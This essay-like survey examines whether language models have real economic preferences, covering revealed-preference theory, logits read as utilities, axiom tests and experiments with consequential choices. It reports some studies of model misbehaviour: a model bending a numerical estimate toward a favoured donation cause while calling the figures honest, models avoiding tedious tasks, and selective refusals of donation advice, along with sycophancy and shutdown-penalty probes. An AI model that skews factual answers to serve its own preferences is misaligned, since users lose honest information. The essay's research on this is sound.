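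In all of these cases, though, the choice has a real effect. The hospital gets its money, whereas nobody receives the meat and tomatoes in a budget question. A defender of the argument could therefore drop the premise about consumption and claim instead that a choice reveals a preference only if some outcome depends on it.

This version has trouble with imaginary questions. Someone who says she would rather have lived in ancient Athens than in ancient Rome may be reporting a real preference, though nothing depends on her answer. Game theory also requires preferences like this. As Hausman points out, a player must rank outcomes that only her opponent can bring about, so preferences can't be limited to the options a person can choose between. An imaginary question carries no penalty for a careless or insincere answer, but her friends still believe the answer about Athens because it fits the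 books she reads and the holidays she takes.

Suppose a trustee buys groceries for an elderly client, and her purchases satisfy GARP for years. An economist could fit a utility function to the receipts, but it would describe the client's tastes, or the trustee's beliefs about them. The trustee might be a vegetarian who buys meat every week. Her own relevant preference is to do the job properly, but the economist couldn't detect it from the receipts until she changed clients.

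An assistant model resembles an agent choosing for a client, because developers train it to serve its users' aims. When the prompt mentions only "a human decision maker", the model's allocation may be a guess at what an unspecified client would want. If its ranking of the options changes whenever the researcher describes a new client, the ranking reflects the model's guess about what each client wants. Any part of the ranking that stays the same across clients is a better candidate for the model's own preference.

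Consuming nothing doesn't prevent a chooser from having preferences, but it removes an ordinary reason for thinking that its answers express them. Researchers who ask a person a hypothetical question about food already know that she eats and has tastes in food. Whether a language model has any such tastes is in dispute, so researchers need other evidence that its answers express preferences.

### What "more is better" assumes

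The budget test cannot supply that support, because it assumes that the chooser cares about the outcome. Afriat's theorem concerns choosers for whom more of something is always better. This is a reasonable assumption for a shopper, who can eat the extra food, store it or give it away. For a model, preferring more could mean ranking situations in which somebody has more food above situations in which they have less. It could also be just a convention of the exercise, under which leaving points unspent counts as a mistake.

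A model might even prefer less meat to more, perhaps out of concern for animals. Suppose it spends all 100 points on tomatoes every time. Its choices satisfy GARP and fit the utility function "tomatoes minus meat". They also fit "tomatoes plus one-twentieth of the meat", because at the exchange rates Chen and colleagues used, a point buys at least 0.1 units of tomatoes and at most 1 unit of meat, so spending it on tomatoes always adds more utility. A perfect GARP score is therefore compatible with a preference for either less meat or more.

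The assumption also excludes the hypothesis behind the argument from non-consumption, which is that the model doesn't care about any of the bundles. A chooser who is indifferent between all bundles can pick anything without acting against its ranking. But the test classifies an indifferent model as inconsistent if it picks at random and scores 0.72. If the same model splits its points evenly, it scores 1 and the theorem supplies a utility function for it, so neither score is evidence about whether the model cares.

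### Preferences as redescriptions or as real states

How much it matters that a model consumes nothing depends on what "preference" means. In a 1977 essay that Hausman discusses, Amartya Sen distinguished two uses of the word in economics. A person may be said to prefer whatever would make her better off, or whatever she chooses. A model that cannot benefit from food has no preference between meat and tomatoes in the first sense, but any model that answers the question has one in the second.

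Hausman rejects defining preference as either personal advantage or choice. Abigail's case shows that preference can differ from personal advantage, and false beliefs can make people's choices differ from their preferences. Someone who prefers coffee may order tea because she wrongly thinks the coffee has run out, so nobody can infer her preference from the order without knowing what she believed.

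Defining preference in terms of choice has a philosophical basis in behaviourism. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) define behaviourism as the view that preferences and other mental states are only constructs for redescribing behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are as real as electrons, which also cannot be observed directly. Their main target is a 2008 paper by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer held that the only content of an economic theory is its implications for choice, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.

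A behaviourist would count any ranking that fits a model's choices as the model's own preference. Whether GPT-3.5 ranked bundles by √A + √B or split its points in proportion to the exchange rates would not matter, as long as both accounts implied the same choices everywhere. The argument from non-consumption would then fail, because a model would not have to care about an outcome to prefer it. The drawback of this view is that the one-line program from earlier would also have preferences.

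Dietrich and List reply that this view confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for instance, use the pots they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. The evidence isn't fixed either, because economists can use verbal reports and physiological measurements alongside choices. When two theories agree on all the existing data, researchers can look for new data on which the theories disagree. For example, the experiment suggested earlier would give the model some tomatoes for free to distinguish a ranking from a splitting rule.

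For a mentalist, the model's own preference would be a real state that produces its allocations and helps explain its other behaviour, and a fitted utility function would be a hypothesis about that state. The state would not have to be in a brain. Dietrich and List oppose reducing decision theory to neuroscience and mention that economists also apply it to firms and animals, so their mentalism doesn't exclude language models on the basis of what they are made of.

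Hausman gives a more specific account, on which preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are rankings, and they are total in the sense that everything influencing a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. "Subjective" means that the ranking covers the alternatives as the chooser understands them. This matters for budget tasks because a model that takes the question for an exercise may be comparing how good the answers look rather than comparing dinners. It could then have a real preference on Hausman's account, but the preference would be about answers, and researchers could not infer anything about food from it.

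Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), argues that Hausman's account is wrong and that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of this kind. If he is right, the useful question about a language model is how well preference theory predicts what it does. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, denies any sharp distinction between mentalist and behavioural approaches. It argues that hypotheses about the functional role of a mental state reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. On that view, the dispute about models is about how many inputs and outputs to consider, and 25 budget questions cover very few of them.

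### Dispositions and interpretation

Dispositional accounts cover a much wider range of behaviour. They define wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites a formulation on which belief and desire are "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent". They are correlative because neither predicts behaviour alone. For example, reaching for a glass is a sign of thirst only in someone who believes the glass contains a drink.

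*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this account to language agents, programs that combine a language model with components such as a memory and a planner. In a simulation by Joon Park and colleagues, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Such an agent is a better candidate for having a desire than a model that answers a question about tomatoes, because its goal can guide many different actions towards one result. *AI Wellbeing* adds that desire may involve other dispositions. For example, some philosophers hold that people's attention is drawn to what they want.

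By this standard, a model would prefer tomatoes to meat if it also favoured tomatoes when it planned a menu, filled an online shopping basket or advised a cook who had left the decision open. But the party planner's goal came from its description, and the same model with another description would pursue a different goal. The desire belongs to the model and description together, and a preference of the model itself would have to persist when the description changed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* distinguishes standing representations, which a network would store in its weights, from passing ones, which occur in the activity a prompt triggers. Separate runs under different descriptions share only the weights, so a ranking that appears in all of them is probably a standing one.

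The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as having beliefs and desires can be a good strategy for predicting its behaviour, whatever its inner workings. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) present a strong form of this view, known as interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify and that the view doesn't require consciousness.

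A good explanation of behaviour has to be better than the alternatives. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of someone who buys a cup of coffee. An explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated than one in terms of her desire for coffee, and not accurate enough about what she would have done in other circumstances to justify the added complexity. For GPT-3.5, the rival explanation is the proportional split, which is simpler than a ranking of bundles and fits the original allocations about as well. An interpretationist would therefore have little reason to credit GPT-3.5 with a preference between foods, but might credit a model with other preferences based on other behaviour.

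Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Their conclusion would be especially damaging for hypothetical choices, because a model's answer of "50 units of meat" is connected to actual meat only by what the words mean. If they mean nothing, the answer is not about meat. A rat that presses one lever more often than another means nothing by it, but the lever delivers food, so the press is connected to an outcome. Choices that a model must carry out would likewise be less exposed to this objection.

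### Reading logits as utilities

People's utilities are hidden, but researchers can look inside a language model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, proposes reading them off the numbers from which the model picks its next token. For each token i in its vocabulary, the network computes a score uᵢ, called a logit. The softmax rule converts the logits into probabilities:

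P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the sampling temperature. If the logits for the answers A and B are 2 and 1 and those for all other tokens are negligible, the model picks A with a probability of 73 per cent at τ = 1 and 88 per cent at τ = 0.5.

Economists know this formula from the random utility model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to explain choices between separate options. In it, the chooser assigns each option the value

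Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

and takes the option with the highest value. The term uᵢ is the stable part of utility, and εᵢ is a random shock from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below ε is exp(−e^(−ε)).

The two rules choose option i with the same probability. Under the rule with random shocks, option i is chosen if every other shock εⱼ is smaller than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. For a given εᵢ, the probability of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one for each other option. Averaging over εᵢ, with the substitution t = e^(−εᵢ), gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from 0 to infinity, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ). The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax probability of option i.

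Buchanan and Foster conclude that a language model's logits can serve as its utility index. An econometrician has to estimate a person's utility index from their choices, but anyone with access to a model's weights can read its logits directly.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to everything a language model writes. Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 3?" and gives option A, 51, a logit of 7 and option B, 54, a logit of 2. It picks A more than 99 per cent of the time. According to the proof, it behaves exactly like a chooser for whom 51 has 5 more units of utility than 54, but nobody would conclude that it likes 51. In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered labels. Buchanan and Foster mention that some models tend to begin an answer with formatting marks such as asterisks. If logits were literally utilities,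 these marks would have utilities on the same scale as the investments.

Buchanan and Foster have a partial answer to the arithmetic example. A factual question has a correct answer, but no analysis can determine how much risk is worth taking for a higher return, so only a preference can settle it. This explains why they study investments instead of sums, but it doesn't establish that the model's choice expresses a preference. The softmax rule also picks a word to follow "The weather was", even though no single word is correct.

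They also recognise that the formula alone is not enough. Logits are numbers, so those from a single prompt always give a consistent ordering. Whether the orderings from different prompts agree has to be tested, and Buchanan and Foster write that their axioms of rational choice are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more generally that methods which match a network's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

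### Axiom tests on twelve models

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested seven models with public weights and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. None of them reasoned before answering. Each question described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to name the one it preferred in a single token. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with returns from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

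| Property | What it requires | Range over the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as one portfolio changes from worse than another to better | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favouring A over C after favouring A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answering with one of the offered labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
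| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios after the addition of a third that is worse than both | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Label symmetry | Giving two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |

The lowest transitivity score belongs to Claude 4.5 Haiku. The discussion in the paper overlooks it and gives the minimum as 0.957.

The high scores for monotonicity and transitivity show that the models process the numbers coherently. A model that simply judged which of two numbers is larger would also score highly, so these tests don't distinguish a preference from knowledge. Every investor who likes return and dislikes risk would choose a portfolio with higher return and lower risk, and a model could know this without caring about money.

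The estimated attitudes to risk are more informative, because investors disagree about how much risk to take. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. A chooser with Qwen's β would prefer a return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 to a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, while a chooser with Ministral's β would prefer the second, safer portfolio. The softmax formula does not account for this difference, so it must come from the models' training. Developers can also set β deliberately through further training.

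The low scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that logits are utilities. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 for label symmetry, meaning nearly all the probability went to one label. Buchanan and Foster reply that this has no economic cost, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. They are right about behaviour, since a person who always takes the left-hand one of two identical tins of soup isn't irrational and may still have sound preferences between different soups.

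But the reply doesn't justify treating the logits as a measure of utility. For Qwen 3 14B, a score of 0.001 implies an average gap of more than 7 logits between two labels for the same portfolio. According to the fitted function, that gap corresponds to a difference of roughly 11 percentage points in expected return. If the logits measured utility, the same portfolio would have far more utility as option A than as option B.

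It is also unclear whether the bias affects only identical options. Buchanan and Foster say in one place that it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and in another that it appears when they are nearly identical. To remove it from most of their tests, they asked each question again with the labels swapped and averaged the two results, which works if the label adds a constant amount to the logit. A constant worth 11 points of return would decide many real choices. If the bias is instead confined to identical portfolios, it is harmless, but it isn't the constant that their statistical model assumes. In either case, the perfect monotonicity scores come from averaging the results of two questions, and a user normally asks only one.

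Adding an irrelevant option also changed the logits. On the scale that Buchanan and Foster use, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and the best score, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, to a factor of about 1.2. Such changes often don't affect the choice. If a model is 100 times as likely to pick A as B, dividing the odds by 15 still leaves A well ahead, but if it is only 3 times as likely to pick A, the same change makes B more likely. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability becomes visible only when the options are close.

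### Several orderings in one model

Even the order in which models rank options may be less stable outside finance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models with public weights to compare every pair from lists of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels.

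The researchers tested for a property that choices must have if they come from a single ordering with independent random noise. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. The data violated this in nearly every case, and the violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of options at a time. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

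This test is stricter than the transitivity test on portfolios. A model that picked A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent, would fail it even though it usually chose A over both other options. Portfolios are also easier to order consistently, since each consists of two numbers that one formula can combine.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several orderings, each of them consistent. Suppose it answers a third of the time from the ordering A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This is the voting paradox Condorcet described in 1785, with orderings in place of voters. The researchers' statistical model allows up to five orderings and, for each one, some probability of answering at random. They fitted it to four-fifths of the pairs and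 used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the half-lives and little or no gain for jokes and city populations.

On the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figure is close to the method's maximum of five, and the method was reliable only up to four in tests on artificial data. The human answers gave 2.57, but they came from a large crowd, so several orderings would be expected. The answers from six of the seven models were more like those of a crowd than those of one person with a settled view.

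Some models needed several orderings for the factual questions too, which counts against concluding from the statistics alone that these models hold several sets of values at once. In one of DeepSeek-R1's orderings of 50 cities by population, Denver came third, and in another it came 41st. This difference reflects confusion about Denver rather than two opinions about what makes a city large. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual results to confusion and the moral ones to a plurality of values, but the statistical pattern is the same, so the difference in interpretation comes from the subject of the questions. They also state that their orderings describe choices "as if" they came from such a source and imply nothing about the mechanism, and that correlated noise could produce similar data.

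Whether the choices express a preference depends partly on when the language model switches between orderings. If it keeps one ordering throughout a conversation, each conversation could have an efficiency score near 1 while different conversations disagreed, and the rankings would look like those of different characters. If it switches from one question to the next, there is no stable chooser even within a conversation. The fitted model assumes that an ordering is drawn afresh for every comparison, so researchers cannot use it to tell these cases apart. They could instead ask for many comparisons in one conversation and check whether a single ordering fits them.

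### How much invariance a preference requires

No account of preference can demand perfect invariance, because people don't meet that standard. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles run in cycles. Marketing researchers have long known that adding a clearly inferior product can draw buyers towards the product it most resembles. Buchanan and Foster found the same kind of failure with their third portfolio. Hausman regards the axioms of preference theory as idealisations that no one fully satisfies. In his view, a preference only has to be capable of satisfying them, and incomplete preferences still count.

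Some apparent inconsistencies disappear once the options are described in more detail. One of Hausman's examples is a person who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there is none. She looks inconsistent only if bread with butter and bread without it are counted as the same option. Without some limit, though, redescribing the options could excuse any inconsistency. A model that preferred whichever portfolio was labelled A would count as consistent if the label were treated as part of the option. A sensible limit is to count two descriptions as different options only if someone could have a reason to care about the difference. Someone could have a reason to care about butter, but not about a portfolio's label or whether a price is written as units per point or points per unit.

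The size of a failure also matters. A small label effect that decides only near-ties is compatible with a definite ranking of everything else, but one worth 11 points of return would leave little of the ranking in place. Even when people and models both fail, the sizes of their failures can differ considerably. When Chen and colleagues restated the prices, GPT-3.5's average score fell almost six times as far as people's.

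Researchers can also reasonably expect more consistency across wordings from a model than from a person. When a person gives two different answers to the same question about food, researchers can attribute the difference to inattention, because they have independent grounds for thinking that she has tastes and can watch what she eats. They have no such check for a model in a budget task. Agreement between its answers to differently worded questions is then most of the evidence that it has a preference, and each unexplained disagreement weakens that evidence.

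## Hypothetical answers and choices with consequences

Researchers can test what a person says she would buy by offering her the same choice with real money. They cannot give a language model goods such as meat or tomatoes, so they have looked for other checks. In some, the model must carry out the option it picks. In others, researchers measure its preferences in one setting and test whether they predict its behaviour in another.

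### What real stakes change in people

In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that differed in how much participants' pay depended on their performance. Most commonly, higher pay made no difference to average performance, although it usually made performance less variable. It often improved performance on judgement tasks, where more effort leads to better answers. Real payment also tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks. But no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality just by raising the stakes.

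In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury showed that people's risk-taking can differ between real and imaginary prizes. Their participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in a series of pairs, and the researchers multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. Participants became much more cautious when the larger prizes were in cash, but larger imaginary prizes made little difference to their choices. People imagining a large prize evidently didn't foresee how cautious they would be with a real one.

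People also tend to overstate how much they would pay for things when the question is hypothetical, which economists call hypothetical bias. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experimental studies in a 2001 meta-analysis and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. The size of the bias depended on the format of the question and on whether the good was public or private.

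An efficiency score can miss this kind of bias. Suppose a woman dividing money between herself and a stranger gives away half of every imaginary budget but only a fifth of every real one. She gives a fixed share in each case, so she scores 1 both times, even though her hypothetical answers misrepresent what she would do with real money. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people were about as consistent with food, where their choices were hypothetical, as with money shared with a stranger, where choices could affect a bonus. The comparison is loose because the goods differ, but it gives no sign that real stakes made people much more consistent.

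To check the woman's answers, a researcher can pick one of her decisions at random and carry it out. The researcher could do part of this with a model too, by paying the stranger whatever the model gave away. However, the model's only information about the payment comes from the prompt, which is the same whether or not the researcher keeps the promise, and the model finishes its answer before anyone is paid. People in an experiment also have to trust the researcher, but they may have been paid before, and they leave with the cash. For a model, then, hypothetical and real stakes differ only in how the prompt describes them, unless the consequence occurs within the same conversation.

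### Three concepts that assume a stake

Alexander and Kling conclude that three concepts in their validity framework have no direct analogue for a language model, because all three presuppose a respondent with something at stake.

Economists can test the criterion validity of hypothetical choices by comparing them with choices made for real payments. For a language model, Alexander and Kling propose asking whether its statements match its actions. Researchers would have to test this on models that work as agents.

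A question is incentive compatible if answering truthfully is in the respondent's interest. Suppose a household would pay up to $300 a year for cleaner water and believes that a referendum will decide the matter. Its best choice is to vote for a tax of $200 and against a tax of $400. If a survey instead asks for the most it would pay, the household might give a low figure to keep its tax down, or a high one to get the policy adopted. A model pays no tax, so it has no financial reason to answer truthfully or untruthfully. But it may have learned in training that people rate agreeable answers highly. Alexander and Kling therefore treat sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the corresponding problem for models.

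Consequentiality means that respondents believe the survey matters. Someone who expects officials to ignore the results has little reason to think hard about her answers. Alexander and Kling suggest asking whether a model behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real. An economist can make a survey consequential by arranging for officials to use it, but this may not affect a model's answers.

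### A referendum on water quality

Alexander and Kling applied the rest of the framework to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a survey that Vossler and colleagues published in 2023, in which households in three US river basins voted on policies to improve water quality in return for an annual tax over five years. The models acted as advisers to a family of four and voted on nine policies at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes. Each model answered every combination ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes across the six models.

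In this setup the family, rather than the model, has a stake in the choice. As with the trustee's groceries, the answers measure how well the model serves a client, not what the model wants. This makes inconsistency easier to judge, because an adviser who recommends offering less money for a policy that delivers more has made a mistake, while a person who makes such an offer may have cognitive limits.

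The most basic test was whether support fell as the tax rose. In the first round, with a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. Support fell to 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models. Both also passed every other theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. One was whether a model's votes implied a value for improving the whole region at least as high as for improving the local watershed inside it, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed in five of eight comparisons. The tests were fairly lenient, though, because the taxes stopped at $3,000 and many comparisons passed by default.

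The models passed the tests, but their valuations still differed greatly from people's. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimated values averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The models' values also rose faster with income. A 10 per cent increase in income raised them by roughly 10 to 22 per cent, while surveys of people usually find an increase well below 10 per cent. The human figures are survey answers too, so they don't establish what the improvements are worth. If hypothetical bias inflated the human figures, the models' values would be even further from what households would actually pay.

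Alexander and Kling also asked the four older models to name the highest tax the household should accept. When the household's income was $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet both models had voted for a tax of $3,000 when advising a poorer household. The open-ended answers also depended on whether the model could reason before naming a figure. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high with reasoning as without, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high.

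With people, an economist could settle such a conflict by collecting the tax, but nothing settles whether Haiku's vote or its stated maximum is closer to its real judgement, or whether it has one. The votes could reflect a general tendency to say yes. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first and plan to test whether swapping the options changes the results. The budget-choice tasks in the GPT-3.5 experiment have a similar weakness, since the format of the question also changed that model's allocations.

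### Models that must do what they choose

A model's choice can have a consequence within the conversation if the model has to carry it out. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked.

One of their experiments tested whether models avoid tedious work. Each choice was between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and humorous expansions of acronyms. A model with only a general tendency to choose less writing would favour the short version of both kinds, so the researchers measured how much more strongly models favoured the short version when the task was tedious.

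For each model and task, they fitted the probability of choosing the shorter version as

P = σ(a + b log₂T),

where T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Averaging P over the range of lengths gives one figure for each task. Tedium aversion is the figure for tedious tasks minus the figure for creative ones.

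Wang and colleagues found that models usually favoured the short version more when the task was tedious, and that this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that never do.

A model might avoid the tedious tasks because it has learned to avoid errors rather than because it dislikes tedium. Anyone can check the answers to these tasks, and a longer list offers more chances to make an error, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by including tedious tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list.

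In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200. More capable models chose in cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. This supports the preference reading to the extent that a stable ranking should produce few cycles.

Some models, however, strongly favoured the option in one position, first or second. Since the order was random, a model that always took the first option would in effect choose at random within each pair, and a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. Without the six models that had strong position biases, the correlation for questions was −0.60. In a third experiment, with tasks from various occupations, the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42) after the same exclusion. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choices based on position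 are incoherent too. They are right about coherence, but the unfiltered trend may mainly show that capable models have weaker position biases.

The occupational choices also had smaller consequences than they appeared to. To save money, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens, so the models only began the work. The models had no information about this limit when they chose, so it shouldn't have affected their decisions.

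Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't obviously explain them. For example, an aversion to tedium is unexpected in models that people pay to do tedious work. But they had no access to base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, so they could not establish which stage of training produced a given preference. Models may have learned the aversion to tedium from people's frequent written complaints about boring work.

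It is also unclear whether having to do the task gives the model a stake. Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices, which work because researchers already know that participants care about money. A model that didn't care which task it did would lose nothing by choosing carelessly, so requiring it to do the task doesn't guarantee a sincere choice. The requirement does answer the objection that nothing depends on the choice, because the choice determines what the model writes next. It also means the results describe something the model does, whatever the explanation.

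A closer counterpart to Holt and Laury's comparison would present each pair of tasks twice, once when the model has to do the task it chooses and once when it is told it won't have to. If the model avoided long lists only when it had to sort them, that would be evidence that the consequence affected its choice. If it chose the same way both times, hypothetical questions about tasks would be a reasonable substitute for real ones, though the same wouldn't necessarily be true of questions about food.

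### Imaginary penalties and prizes

Researchers have also described consequences for the model itself. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered models a choice of 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing capacity, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that disliked the penalty should give up the extra point once the penalty became severe enough. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time.

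The researchers examined 48 combinations of a model and a type of consequence. According to the paper's abstract, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed meaningfully coherent preferences. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise points. A model that always chose 3 might have been following that instruction. It might also have treated the penalty as part of a game, since nobody was going to delete the model.

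In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. One version of the prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome near the top of that model's ranking, and the other version said the outcome would be near the bottom. A panel of language models, which did not see the prizes, judged which text was better.

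The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt compared with second prompt | Comparisons won by the first, excluding ties | Model and task combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize, low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do well, no such urging | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
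| Harmful prize, no prize | 40.5% | not applicable |

The confidence interval for the first row is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so if preferred prizes improved the writing at all, the average effect was small. Larger differences between the prizes in the fitted ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

This result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, since a conscientious professional might also write equally well for a charity she loves and one she finds merely acceptable. But the models had room to improve, because urging them to do well made their writing better. Their disbelief in the prizes can't fully explain the result either, since the harmful prizes were just as imaginary and made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful prizes because models had probably learned in post-training to avoid such causes. The models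 seem to have reacted to obviously bad causes but not to the finer distinctions in their own rankings.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) found stronger effects when the outcome depended on the model's answer rather than the quality of its writing. In one task, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and said that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and a bad cause would if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one example with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started from an estimate of 54 million and kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the figures as honest.

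The same researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick between two activities at random for a user who couldn't decide. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomize the choice. This is useful evidence for the preference reading, because a request for a random choice doesn't call for ranking the activities.

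In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This appears to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but a transfer benefits the recipient directly, while a better essay would help only by winning a competition. Models may act on a preference when the next step clearly serves it but not when the connection is less direct.

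### Whether one set of answers predicts another

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models' preferences predict several kinds of behaviour. Five leading models compared 72 entities in pairs and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two methods had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities should receive a donation, and this advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98.

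The advice is a weaker test of behaviour than these numbers suggest. Asking which entity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation, and the prompt described the decision as subjective. The results are good evidence of convergent validity but provide little evidence about criterion validity. The refusals are more informative because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the question involved entities they liked less.

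Performance depended much less on preference. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. On longer agentic tasks, the researchers found no effect.

A model's description of its own preferences can also be a poor guide to its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models simplified medical cases. Each model estimated the probability p that a patient had a disease and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If the loss is F for a false alarm, M for a missed case and D for deferring, the expected loss is F(1 − p) for diagnosing, Mp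 for ruling out and D for deferring. Suppose F = 1, M = 5 and D = 0.5. A doctor who puts the probability at 30 per cent has expected losses of 0.7, 1.5 and 0.5, so she should defer. At 60 per cent they are 0.4, 3 and 0.5, so she should diagnose the disease.

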